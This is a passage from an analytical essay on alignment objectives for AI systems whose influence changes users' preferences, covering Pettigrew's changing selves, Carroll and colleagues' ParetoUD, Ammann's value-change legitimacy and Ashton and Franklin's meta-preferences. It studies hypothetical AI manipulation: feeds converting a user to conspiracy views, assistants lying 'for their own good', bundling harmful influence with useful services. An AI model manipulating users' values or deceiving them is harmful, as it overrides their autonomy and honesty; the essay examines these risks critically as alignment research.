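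In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI to support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. Their group includes researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They describe four kinds of theory about what a good life consists of: happiness, fulfilled desires, goods such as close relationships that count whether or not anyone wants them, or the exercise of virtues such as courage. They don't choose one, and say individuals and communities should decide what the system pursues. The system would mostly follow a user's own long-term goals, and could resist impulsive requests that conflict with them. Users could instead choose an AI that simply follows instructions.

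Some of their suggested measures of success, such as whether users shift from impulsive to reflective desires, could cause trouble if companies trained AI on them. A chatbot rewarded for that shift would have an incentive to change what its users want, or at least to get them to talk as if they had changed.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, reject aggregated human preferences as a target. Their objective is competence, meaning solving the user's actual problem, and the AI may not violate factual accuracy, honesty or lawfulness to solve it better. The user's goal determines which outcome counts. For example, they would judge a business plan by whether the business is viable, not by whether the user likes the plan.

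For Alice, this would be better than training her assistant to maximise her satisfaction, because soothing her worries does nothing for her health. But it works only once somebody has decided what her goal is, and she has given two conflicting instructions. Someone browsing a feed after work may have no goal to measure competence against.

### Who picks the standpoint, and can an AI learn it?

Edelman and colleagues observe that economists who correct people's preferences have to borrow standards from elsewhere. Someone must decide what counts as full information, or which conditions, such as addiction, disqualify a choice. Their own approach still requires someone to decide what counts as a value and to design the interviews that bring values out. *Positive Alignment* leaves open whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions have the standing to define flourishing.

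A designer who distrusts all of these might hope an AI could learn the right standpoint by observing people and correcting for their biases. Owain Evans and his co-authors did something like this in 2015 by inferring people's preferences together with specific biases, such as overvaluing immediate rewards.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user values a late-night video at 4 and the benefits of a good night's sleep at 10, but perceives the value of anything $D$ hours away as divided by $1 + D/4$. At 11 p.m., the video is immediate and feels worth 4, while the benefits of sleep are eight hours away and feel worth about 3.3, so she watches. At noon, the video is 11 hours away and feels worth about 1.1, while the benefits of sleep are 19 hours away and feel worth about 1.7, so she plans to go to bed. A system that assumes this kind of bias can estimate her underlying values from enough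 such choices, and those values imply that it should not offer her the video.

But we can't tell from her choices whether to trust her at noon or at night. At noon she may underestimate how much she will enjoy the evening. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this difficulty is general. They represent a person as a reward function $R$, which captures what she values, and a planner $p$, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all her biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\dot\pi = p(R)$, and has to infer both $R$ and $p$ from it.

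For any reward function whatever, some planner produces exactly the observed behaviour. The proof is one line, because a planner can simply ignore the reward function and output what the person does. If the user always watches the video, each of these explanations fits perfectly:

| Explanation | Score for watching | Score for sleeping | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| She does what she values most | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher score |
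| She does what she values least | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower score |
| Her values play no part | 0 | 0 | Watches, whatever the scores |

Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward function. This doesn't help, because the three explanations in the table do little more than restate the behaviour, so they are about as simple as any explanation can be. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also leaves behaviour unchanged and barely lengthens the program, so an AI can't use simplicity to decide whether to give people what they value or the exact opposite.

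A friend would say that the user values sleep but gives in to temptation at night. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that sensible explanations like this one are much more complicated, because they have to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and some change their minds when they hear arguments for the other side.

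More observation can't solve the problem, because the proof already assumes that the AI knows everything the person would do. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that experiments in varied environments can sometimes reveal people's rewards, but these need assumptions about how people choose. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out how far people can depart from the standard assumptions before the inferences go wrong. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) instead proposes training on behaviour in tasks where researchers already know the rewards. That is feasible for a game with a set goal, but no company has a sample of users whose true interests in politics it already knows.

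The result doesn't make privileged reward hopeless. Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair", because people constantly judge one another's biases and often agree. To do so, they must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. A designer can build in such assumptions, such as that people's considered statements are a better guide than what they click on at midnight. But these assumptions are partly about values, so the designer can't choose a standpoint from data alone.

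### When the right standpoint leads somewhere unpleasant

Even with the right $\theta^*$, the AI may lead people into states of mind where they hate what it does, as happened to Derek, the unhappy poet. Their misery counts only as far as it matters from the chosen standpoint. Full information makes such misery less likely, because an informed Derek would know that he would hate the life and might give up his ambition. But he might also keep it, since wanting to write poetry even if it makes him unhappy isn't a mistake about the facts.

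The risk is greater if the standpoint is a theory of flourishing that puts excellence above comfort. Suppose a company scores an hour of violin practice at 5 and an hour of anything else at 3. Its AI will talk a user into practising all day if it can, even if she scores those hours at −10. The philosopher Connie Rosati, whose article Norlin reviews, argues that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. A life of practice that the user never comes to value seems to fail that test, though a defender could say that worthwhile lives contain a lot of struggle.

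### The paternalism objection

The more general complaint is that such an AI treats people like children. A user asks for one thing and gets another, because a better-informed version of her would supposedly prefer it. If she protests, the designers can reply that she isn't fully informed, and nobody can ask the better-informed version whether they are right. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned in 1958 that rulers who claim to know what people's "real" selves want can coerce actual people and call it freedom, and the designers could do the same even if they are sincere.

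In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave two reasons for letting people run their own lives. The first is that they usually know their own circumstances and feelings best. An AI with years of someone's conversations might eventually know these better than she does, so this reason could weaken. The second is that a person's own way of living has value because it is her own, even if it isn't the best available. This would still be a reason not to let an AI run her life, even if it was always right about what was good for her.

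Yudkowsky accepts much of the objection when humans deal with other humans. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people are bad at extrapolating one another's wishes and too fond of interfering. He doesn't extend this to a powerful AI, because an AI that warned Fred his wish was deadly and then granted it would not be helping him.

Ordinary users share some of this worry. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports a survey in which attempts to influence users were among the most disliked features of AI. About 18% of respondents opposed them, often because they wanted to make their own decisions or suspected bias from companies, governments or religious bodies.

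One reply is to enforce only a floor of basic protections and leave the rest to the user. Kazeev and Phan's constraints are one such floor, and Laukkonen and colleagues suggest anchoring AI to widely shared values such as physical and psychological safety. Setting a floor requires less confidence about what is good for people than adopting a complete theory of flourishing. Critics say that Kazeev and Phan's version reflects Western values. Kazeev and Phan concede that it comes from a tradition, but answer that each part can be tested without relying on anyone's preferences, for example by checking whether a claim is true. Their floor would exclude the false claims in Bob's conspiracy videos, but it gives no guidance on whether to interest someone in running or chess.

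Kazeev and Phan also identify a "paternalism loophole". An AI judged only by outcomes would learn to lie to people for their own good, such as by overstating a treatment's benefits so that patients stick to it, or a runner's prospects so that she finishes her marathon training. They close the loophole by making honesty a constraint, so that no benefit can justify a lie. The AI may still choose what to emphasise, as an honest doctor would. A feed would therefore keep a great deal of power, because it works almost entirely by choosing what to emphasise.

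A second reply is that the AI should hold users only to aims they have stated themselves. This would usually be only weak paternalism. Laukkonen and colleagues compare it to hiring a lawyer, where the client benefits from expert judgement but keeps the final choice. They distinguish such "consented guidance" from goals that others define or enforce. They don't settle when an AI may resist a user's current request, which is the case that gives the objection its force.

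Stated aims can also be inaccurate. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people chose between lotteries and also wrote a prompt for an AI agent that would choose for them. On average, their choices conveyed their preferences better than their prompts did, largely because they struggled to put those preferences into words. People would presumably find it even harder to describe how they want to live. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a guided dialogue with a language model to help people do this kind of describing. But it assumes that people often form their preferences while reflecting, so the model's questions may shape the aims they are meant to discover.

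Consent given in advance is the strongest reply in cases like Alice's. Her standing order resembles that of Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast before they passed the Sirens. It largely answers Berlin's worry, because it comes from an actual person rather than an imagined better one. But the Alice who wants fast food is an actual person too. She is locked in if she can never cancel the order, but the order is useless if she can cancel it as soon as she is hungry. A reasonable compromise is a waiting period, where the assistant refuses tonight but drops the rule if she still wants that a week later.

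Waiting works for cravings because they pass, but it would not help someone whose views a feed has permanently changed. Alice's consent was also specific, since she knew which requests she wanted the assistant to refuse and why. A user who ticks a box allowing a feed to improve her life has not agreed to take up marathons or change her politics, and nobody could list every change she would be agreeing to.

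## Weighing a person's selves, or requiring them to agree

Neither the Alice who banned fast food nor the Alice who wants it tonight has an obvious right to overrule the other. A designer who doesn't want to pick one of them, or appeal to an idealised Alice, can give both a say. The system can weight each self's verdict and combine them into a single score, or it can act only where all the selves agree.

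### A person as a group of selves

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt a child. Part of the difficulty was that becoming a parent might change his values, so he might not live by the values he used to decide. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a draft of his 2019 book, Pettigrew (2018) treats a person in this position as a group made up of their selves at different times. The self making the decision acts for the whole group, much as a government acts for citizens who disagree.

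Pettigrew distinguishes two kinds of utility. A local utility measures how much the person, at one time and by the values they hold then, values an entire possible life. A global utility combines these, and Pettigrew thinks people should decide by it. For a possible life $o$, it is the weighted average

$$G(o) = \sum_i w_i\, u_i(o),$$

where $u_i(o)$ is the local utility that self $i$ gives to that life, $w_i$ is that self's weight, and the weights add up to one. The sum covers only the selves who exist in the life in question. The parent Pettigrew might become therefore helps to score the life with a child but not the childless one. Averaging also requires a common scale for the different selves, with the difficulties that real-time reward has already raised.

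In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2023) works through two numerical cases. In the first, Happy Parent, he slightly prefers to stay childless but would love being a parent if he became one.

| Happy Parent | Childless life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding, or after staying childless | 12 | 8 |
| After adopting | 4 | 128 |

Suppose he gives his present self three times the weight of his future self. The life with a child then scores $\tfrac34 \times 8 + \tfrac14 \times 128 = 38$. The childless life scores 12, because his values don't change in it. So he should adopt, although he would currently rather not. This result would reverse only if he gave his present self more than 29 times the weight of his future self.

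In the second case, Unhappy Parent, he wants a child but would find parenthood a great disappointment, though still better than having stayed childless.

| Unhappy Parent | Childless life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding, or after staying childless | 120 | 128 |
| After adopting | 8 | 12 |

With the same weights, the life with a child scores 99 and the childless life 120, so he should stay childless. Adoption would score higher only if his present self had more than about 93% of the weight.

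The weights matter more for Bob. One course shows him conspiracy content at all ten steps, and the other never shows it. Natural Bob scores the first course at −1,000 and influenced Bob scores it at 1,000. The second course scores 100, because only natural Bob exists in it. If natural Bob's share of the weight is $w$, the first course scores $1{,}000 - 2{,}000w$, which is higher than the second course's 100 whenever $w$ is below 0.45.

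Treating Bob's selves equally can mean two things. If each state of mind gets half the weight, influence scores 0 and loses. If each of the ten moments gets a tenth, influence wins with 800, the same total as under real-time reward, because Bob is his natural self only at the first moment. The second reading is closer to Pettigrew's view of selves as the person at different times, but it lets an AI increase the weight of the changed self by making the change early.

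### Who sets the weights

Pettigrew argues that people may weigh their selves unequally. They have some obligation to give each self at least a little weight, and perhaps more to a past self who made sacrifices or a future self whom the decision will affect especially strongly. Beyond these obligations, they may favour the selves they identify with. But they may give no weight to a self whose values they find morally abhorrent, as a vegetarian might ignore the wishes of the meat-eater they used to be.

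This last exception would let natural Bob exclude the conspiracy theorist. But influenced Bob may find natural Bob's complacency abhorrent and could exclude him on the same grounds. A feed that takes its weights from the user's present outlook can therefore change those weights by influencing the user.

The weights in this theory belong to the person, so a designer has to find out what they are. Pettigrew suggests inferring them from what the person says and has chosen, and from what other people say and choose. If many people give less weight to selves they don't identify with, and someone says they can't recognise themselves in the parent they would become, they probably give that future self little weight in their decision. A designer who thinks a user cares too little about her old age should usually still use her weights, because Pettigrew thinks a nudger should defer to the user's view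 of what is rational.

Most people have never asked themselves how much the runner they might become should count, so there are often no weights to find out. In such cases, Pettigrew would allow a nudge only on strong evidence that, if the person did set their weights, those weights would favour the nudge both before and after it. He accepts statistical evidence from similar people, and a large platform has plenty of that. But he admits that the knowledge his test requires is hard to get.

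Pettigrew also argues that when a government nudges people without such evidence, and so shapes ends they have not yet settled, the wrong lies in the government's power over them. On a common view of autonomy, the nudge may not violate theirs, because that view only requires that people endorse their ends when they reflect on them and on how they came to have them. Someone nudged into parenthood may well do so. Pettigrew extends his point about power to any actor with very significant power over someone's life, and a company that chooses much of what a person reads and watches may qualify.

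### Doubts about weighing at all

Krister Bykvist anticipated much of this when he advised considering the people one could become and how each would evaluate their life. Pettigrew's title alludes to Bykvist's article, *Prudence for Changing Selves*, and Unhappy Parent varies a kind of case that Bykvist introduced. As Carroll and colleagues point out, the advice assumes that the future selves' evaluations are trustworthy, which is reasonable when the change comes from raising a child but much less so when it comes from a system that profits from the change.

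L. A. Paul is more sceptical. Her *Transformative Experience* (2014) argues that there is no rational basis for decisions that change the self. One reason is that someone who has never been a parent, for example, can't know what it would be like for them and so can't say how much they would value it. *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014) notes that her challenge applies to decision theory as an account of how people justify their choices, not to its rules of consistency. An AI could therefore apply a set of weights consistently and still be unable to give a user a good reason for using them. Paul reviewed Pettigrew's book in 2022 and was not convinced. Carroll and colleagues think the book is a significant step forward, but raise two problems of their own.

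The weights given to a person's selves may not be separable from those selves' utilities. Natural Bob already took into account that he might one day enjoy conspiracy content when he scored it −100, so giving influenced Bob a small weight as well would count the same objection twice.

The other problem arises when people reassess their weights as they go. Pettigrew describes a man called Fernando, whose pension scheme offers to give a tenth of his pension to charity once he retires. Fernando would like that now, but he knows that in retirement he will prefer to leave the money to his children. Suppose, with invented numbers, that his selves score the two outcomes like this:

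| | Money to charity | Money to children |
|---|---|---|
| Fernando now | 10 | 6 |
| Fernando retired | 4 | 10 |

If he always gives three quarters of the weight to his present self, this rule favours charity today by 8.5 to 7. When he retires, it favours his children by 9 to 5.5. An assistant that used his current weights at each stage would sign him up now and later try to get him out of the commitment, even though he had followed the same rule throughout.

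Fixing the weights in advance makes the plan consistent, but the plan depends on the weights chosen. Equal weights favour the children at both times, by 8 to 7, while permanently giving three quarters of the weight to the younger Fernando favours charity. Pettigrew doesn't regard the shift as a serious problem for people. He argues that someone choosing on behalf of others has to consider their interests but needn't ask what weights they would use if they were choosing, and that this also applies to choosing on behalf of one's other selves. That seems reasonable for a single decision. It is less helpful for an assistant that makes thousands of connected decisions over decades, because later decisions can waste what was given up for earlier ones.

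### Approval before and after

All these difficulties come from weighing one self's gains against another's losses. A designer can avoid this by having the system act only when every self approves.

Paul and Sunstein's standard for nudges considers only what the person thinks afterwards. The simplest way to require agreement between a person's selves is to require the person's approval beforehand as well. At both times, the test concerns what the person would say if they were well informed and reasoning clearly. This test blocks the nudge in Happy Parent, because the childless self prefers to stay childless.

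Pettigrew nevertheless rejects this version because of the Unhappy Parent case. In that case, the childless self prefers parenthood by 128 to 120, and the disappointed parent prefers it by 12 to 8. Both approve of the nudge, even though it takes someone from a life they value at 120 to one they value at 12. Pettigrew's own condition still requires approval at both times, but that approval must be based on the global utilities, which already take the other selves into account. The unhappy parent's low scores then count against adoption from the start.

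With three quarters of the weight on the present self at each time, the two tests disagree about both cases.

| | Happy Parent | Unhappy Parent |
|---|---|---|
| Each self approves by its own values | Nudge blocked | Nudge allowed |
| Global utilities approve before and after | Nudge allowed | Nudge blocked |

Pettigrew's test gives the more sensible answer about the unhappy parent, but its answer about the happy one is harder to accept. In that case, he says, a government would be wrong to nudge a contentedly childless person into adopting, yet his revised test permits the nudge with the weights he chooses. The future parent's 128 is so high that it outweighs the present self's preference even at a quarter of the weight. An AI that can make users' future selves very enthusiastic could exploit this.

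The dispute is over whether to count how highly each self scores a life or only which life each self prefers. Counting the scores can let a single enthusiastic self decide the outcome, while counting only preferences can let a person's selves unanimously choose a life that makes them miserable.

### Choices that never conflict

Economists have a version of the agreement test that doesn't use scores. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) wanted a way to judge people's welfare from their choices even when those choices are inconsistent. They call an option $x$ unambiguously chosen over $y$, written $x\,P^*\,y$, if the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available, in any of the circumstances the analyst treats as relevant. These circumstances might be different times of day or ways of presenting the same options.

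The user who plans at noon to go to bed early but watches another video at 11 p.m. chooses neither sleep nor the video unambiguously. We can't tell from her choices which time to trust, and Bernheim and Rangel would accept that ambiguity. But if she always picks sleep over a video she has already seen, both at noon and at night, their criterion ranks sleep above the repeat.

The criterion never overrules a choice, and it draws the most distinctions of any criterion with that property. It also never ranks options in a cycle, with $x$ above $y$, $y$ above $z$ and $z$ above $x$, so any finite set of options has at least one that no other option beats.

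A feed can weaken the criterion by creating disagreement. The verdict against conspiracy videos is clear as long as Bob always turns them down, but it becomes ambiguous once the feed has influenced him and he starts choosing them. Bernheim and Rangel let the analyst exclude choices made under conditions that confuse or manipulate people. They also acknowledge that choices from every conceivable situation may conflict so much that they offer almost no guidance. Excluding the manipulated choices would resolve the ambiguity in Bob's case, but the designer would already need to know which choices those are.

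### Unambiguous desirability

Carroll and colleagues bring the agreement test to AI by comparing a policy with the AI doing nothing. A policy $\pi$ is unambiguously desirable if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta.$$

As before, $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the total expected utility that self $\theta$ assigns to the whole policy $\pi$. The idea comes from game theory, where a deal is individually rational if no party would rather walk away from it.

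An AI can satisfy this condition by doing nothing, so Carroll and colleagues add a second one to make it do something useful if it can. The policy must also be Pareto efficient among those that pass, meaning that no other passing policy is at least as good for every self and better for at least one. They call the combined objective ParetoUD. It needs no common scale, because it compares each self's total under one policy only with the same self's totals under others. Unlike the constrained objective, it also allows the AI to change people, provided that all their selves think the result better than having no AI.

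Carroll and colleagues describe unambiguous desirability as a generalisation of Pettigrew's before-and-after condition to policies with many steps. They recognise that he uses global utilities, but the difference is larger than their description suggests, because their condition has each self judge by its own scores, which is the version Pettigrew rejects. In Unhappy Parent, ParetoUD requires the AI to talk the person into adopting, because both selves prefer parenthood to the childless life that would continue if the AI did nothing.

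People can also agree on a choice only because they disagree about the facts. In an example from Pettigrew's draft, Maura and Noni are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington* or stay at home. Both value staying at home at 0. Maura values a biopic of the president at 3 and a political drama at −5, and Noni the reverse. Maura is 75% sure that the film is a biopic, and Noni is 75% sure that it's a drama. Each therefore expects a value of $0.75 \times 3 - 0.25 \times 5 = 1$ from going, so they agree to go. But whichever film it is, one of them will enjoy it and the other will hate it, for an average of −1. A person's earlier and later selves can agree in the same way if the AI has changed the person's beliefs, and unambiguous desirability counts their agreement regardless of the reasons for it.

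### Taylor's career

The condition works best when a person's selves disagree about what is best but agree about what is worst. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The AI can encourage either career or leave Taylor stuck. The following scores are invented, but their order matches the example.

| | Stay stuck | Become a cook | Become a teacher |
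|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided Taylor | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Taylor as a cook | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Taylor as a teacher | 0 | 3 | 10 |

The case is normatively ambiguous, because the cook and the teacher have different favourites. But all three selves rank staying stuck last, so both careers are unambiguously desirable. Both are also Pareto efficient, since moving from one to the other makes some self worse off. Staying stuck is not Pareto efficient, because all three selves prefer either career. The AI should therefore help Taylor choose, which seems right.

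ParetoUD doesn't determine which career the AI should encourage. Carroll and colleagues let the AI break the tie arbitrarily, and suggest that later work might look for a way to share the gains fairly among the selves. A fair division would generally require comparing the selves' gains, which would bring back the common scale that ParetoUD avoids. They also made preliminary attempts to apply standard rules for combining different people's interests, but these didn't obviously lead to better influence. An arbitrary tie-break would decide Taylor's career. If a restaurant chain paid the company to favour cooking, the AI could encourage cooking and still satisfy ParetoUD.

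### Too many vetoes

The main objection, which Carroll and colleagues make themselves, is that the condition is too conservative. Every self has a veto, however small its objection. If the woman who has never cared about running would rate a feed with marathon videos one point below no feed, the feed may not show them, even if the runner she became would rate that feed a thousand points higher.

Selves who may never exist also have a veto. $\Theta$ contains every self that some policy could bring about, including policies that no designer would use. Suppose the AI could also turn Taylor into a contented drifter, who scores staying stuck at 10 and either career at 0. The drifter would veto both careers, even though the AI has no plans to create such a person. A more persuasive AI can bring about more selves, so making an AI more persuasive can never remove a veto and will often add one. If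 a feed could draw users towards almost any outlook, some reachable self will nearly always object.

The requirement that a person's selves agree applies when the AI acts, but not when it does nothing. Pettigrew describes a woman, Cheragh, who is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards, and she would then wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay where they are and she will wish she had. The self with higher standards can veto the AI encouraging her to write, but no self can veto the AI saying nothing. So she doesn't write the novel, because that is what would have happened without the AI.

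Carroll and colleagues reply that if no action passes, designers should ask whether to build the system at all. This works well for a product whose only effect is to make people believe conspiracy theories. It also works for services that people seek out to change themselves, since a pupil who dislikes algebra may still prefer a year with the tutor to a year without. It works less well for something like Cheragh's novel, where a thoughtful friend might rightly encourage her.

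### A useful service can pay for a harmful influence

The condition can have the opposite fault when a system does many things at once, because it applies to the whole policy. A feed's policy covers everything it shows, from messages and local news to conspiracy videos. The calculation below extends Carroll and colleagues' scores for Bob to a case they don't consider.

Suppose the feed also provides a service unrelated to conspiracy theories, such as keeping Bob in touch with his friends. Both of his selves value this service at 200 more than inaction. The feed can also show him conspiracy content once. By their original scores, showing it is 110 worse than inaction for natural Bob and 200 better for influenced Bob.

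| Compared with inaction | Natural Bob | Influenced Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy content alone | −110 | +200 |
| Useful service alone | +200 | +200 |
| Both together | +90 | +400 |

The conspiracy content fails on its own because natural Bob vetoes it, but it passes when bundled with the service because both selves prefer the bundle to having no feed. The bundle is also Pareto efficient, since the service alone would be better for natural Bob but worse for influenced Bob. ParetoUD therefore accepts either the bundle or the service alone.

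The more people depend on a platform, the more harmful influence the company can exert on them without failing the test. A second dose of conspiracy content would bring natural Bob's total to −20, and he would veto it. But if the service were worth 11,000 to him, the feed could influence him 100 times before he preferred to have no feed.

Natural Bob would accept the bundle if the only alternative were no feed at all, but he would much rather have the service without the conspiracy content, which the company could provide. A rule borrowed from bargaining protects him only from deals that are worse than no deal. Carroll and colleagues say that their condition guarantees "no harm to any 'self'", but this is true only of the total effect, measured against a world without the system.

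### Judging each influence separately

An obvious repair is to make every influence pass on its own. Let $\pi_{-i}$ be the policy that is the same as $\pi$ except that it leaves out influence $i$. The AI could then include that influence only if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{-i}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta.$$

If the service is in place either way, adding the conspiracy content leaves natural Bob 110 worse off, so he can veto the content no matter how much he values the service.

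Judging each change separately makes the condition still more conservative, because it also blocks combinations of changes that every self would welcome. Suppose an assistant could persuade a user to train early in the morning, which would make her present self 10 points worse off and her later self 30 points better off. It could also persuade her to spend more evenings out with friends, which would make her present self 30 points better off and her later self 10 points worse off. Together, the two changes would leave each self 20 points better off, but if they are judged separately, each is vetoed by the self it makes worse off. Many reasonable plans have this structure, including most that combine an effort with a reward.

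The repair can also miss harm that many small influences produce together. Suppose it takes 50 posts to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, no single post has any other effect, and the feed shows him 60. Leaving out any one post would still leave 59, enough to convert him. Each post therefore passes the test, although natural Bob would strongly object to the whole series. To catch this, the designers would also have to test combinations. A feed with 1,000 possible influences has 499,500 pairs and far more combinations of 50.

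In an open-ended setting, the designers don't even have a list of influences to test. They could group posts by subject and require each group to pass, so that messages from friends could no longer make up for conspiracy videos. But a "politics" group might contain both reliable information about how to vote and the videos that natural Bob objects to. If he valued the voting information enough, the group would pass despite the videos.

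## Rules and limits in place of a single objective

Requiring a person's selves to agree tests only a policy's results. The policy passes if every self prefers it to the alternative, whether the feed changed Bob's mind with evidence or with tricks. Many people think the method matters at least as much as the result. If they are right, designers need rules about how an AI may change people, in addition to whatever score it maximises.

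### Legitimate and illegitimate change

*The Value Change Problem*, a sequence of essays by the researcher Nora Ammann, argues for such rules. Ammann borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it concerns the procedures of institutions. A change in someone's values is legitimate if it came about in an acceptable way, whether or not the new values are good. An AI can go wrong by causing illegitimate changes or by preventing legitimate ones.

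In the essays, three people come to love jazz. One of them, Daniel, is bored at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening attentively until he appreciates the music as his friend does. Another, Elsa, joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Both end up with the same taste, so whatever is wrong in Elsa's case must be in how she acquired it. Ammann suggests that whether such a change is wrong depends on how far the person directed it and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

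In a harder case, a recommender shows Finley a lot of jazz videos, and a few weeks later Finley is obsessed with jazz. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley never set out to like jazz, the company's financial interests shaped the selection, and platforms of this kind can encourage compulsive watching. Ammann finds the case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate, and it is typical of feeds. The woman who took up running was in Finley's position, and so was any user who drifted into a conspiracy theory. If the feed led both users in the same way, the two cases are equally legitimate under Ammann's criterion, whereas a standard based on informed preferences would distinguish them by whether the users' new beliefs are true.

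One reader objected that some good changes can't safely be stopped or reversed partway, though someone might endorse them both before and after. Ammann takes this objection seriously and accepts that the criterion will rule out some good changes. For example, it would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people could back out. But Ammann thinks giving up on legitimacy would risk much worse outcomes.

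A less obvious danger is that an AI could prevent legitimate change. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse. When a school adopts grade averages, pupils and teachers concentrate on what grades measure and pay less attention to curiosity or wisdom, so they become less likely to notice that the grades leave something out. An AI that optimises hard for a fixed list of values could have the same effect over much more of life. In one of the essays, George asks an AI assistant to suggest a new hobby. If it matches its suggestions to the values he already has, it will never propose anything he would have to learn to appreciate, as Daniel learned to appreciate jazz. A ban on manipulation would not help George, because nobody has manipulated him.

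### Asking people how they want to change

In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) propose letting users decide which changes to their preferences are welcome. Users have meta-preferences, which are attitudes towards their own preferences. Someone can enjoy a film and wish they didn't, or dislike exercise and dislike that about themselves. Path-specific objectives and penalties on unnatural shifts ignore meta-preferences because they depend only on whether and how the recommender caused a change, not on whether the user is glad of it. For example, one of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would rather enjoy them, so a recommender that preserved this dislike would not be helping.

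People also care about what causes the change. The mushroom-hater might welcome good recipes but object to a company engineering a craving. Ashton and Franklin call such attitudes preference-change preferences. In their view, an outsider manipulates someone by deliberately changing that person's preferences without permission, whether or not the change is hidden.

Their remedy is consent. A recommender that could predict how a recommendation would change a user could ask for permission before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's contents. It could also tell users what it has inferred about them. A user who learns that the system has classified her as a fan of 1970s musicals can say whether she recognises that taste as her own, and the system can treat it as an anomaly if she doesn't.

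One post rarely changes anyone much, so an informative request would have to cover a long series of posts and say something like "these videos may make you a runner", which requires a forecast that no company can make reliably. Ashton and Franklin also concede that a recommender could change users' meta-preferences first and then get permission for the rest. They expect meta-preferences to be fairly stable. Passing a fast-food restaurant, for example, affects what people want for lunch but not whether they want to be healthy. But a feed could change meta-preferences over several years, and influenced Bob would happily permit the conspiracy videos that natural Bob would refuse.

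Companies that value information for its predictive power also probably have little commercial reason to ask users what tastes they would like to have. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) observes that companies had largely abandoned systems that use people's ratings, because ratings predicted behaviour less well than past behaviour did. What users say about the tastes they would like to have will probably predict their clicks even less well.

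### The standards of a good assistant

Some people have no settled view about how they want to change. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences of any kind are the wrong target for a general assistant. If someone's preferences change only because they learn more, the assistant can aim at what they would want if they were informed. But values also change through drift, deliberate effort or a transforming experience, and in those cases the later values are no better informed than the earlier ones. The paper also sees little promise in adding up the verdicts of a person's selves at different times. It argues that this requires choosing how to weight each self, and that it ignores the practical unity that makes someone a person and not a collection of moments.

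They would instead hold each AI system to the standards of its role. For a general assistant, this means the ideal of a good assistant, who admits to being unsure what the person values and doesn't assume that a preference shown in one setting applies in another. When options are hard to compare, the assistant helps the person understand them without pretending to know which is better. It puts the person's values ahead of a passing request when the two conflict, and lets those values change through reflection, exploration or even drift, without manipulating or restricting them. It also respects other people, and may refuse to help a user harm them.

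This ideal improves on some of the earlier objectives. ParetoUD left the AI free to pick Taylor's career arbitrarily, whereas a good assistant would explain what cooking and teaching involve and leave the choice to Taylor. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that developers already train chatbots to meet standards more than to satisfy preferences. The raters in RLHF usually judge whether a response is helpful, truthful or harmless, so their answers are evidence about those standards rather than about what they personally want. Raters can still misjudge a response, as sycophancy shows.

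A feed's role is harder to define. Librarians, newspaper editors and shopkeepers all choose what people see, but by different standards. A librarian makes books about running easy to find for anyone who wants them. An editor puts the election on the front page whether or not readers asked for it, and a shopkeeper places whatever sells next to the till. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its standards. That may be the fairest approach, but it doesn't tell a designer what to build until they finish negotiating.

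### Why limits, and not penalties

A designer who has settled on a standard still has to combine it with the AI's score. The easy way is to subtract a penalty for each violation. Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, object that success elsewhere can then offset the violation. In their view, a helpful answer doesn't make it acceptable to leak private data, and they would treat non-manipulation the same way wherever it applies as a constraint.

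Bob's scores show how a penalty can fail. Over ten steps, real-time reward gives 800 for always influencing him and 100 for leaving him alone. If the designer subtracts 1,000 from any course of events that includes influence, the 800 drops to −200 and the AI leaves him alone. Over 100 steps, influence scores 9,800 before the penalty and 8,800 after it, against 1,000 for inaction, so the AI converts him despite the penalty. Subtracting 90 for every dose of conspiracy content would protect him at any horizon, but only because 90 is the gain per step in this example. A designer using penalties would need the right figure for every kind of influence, while a limit works whatever the gain.

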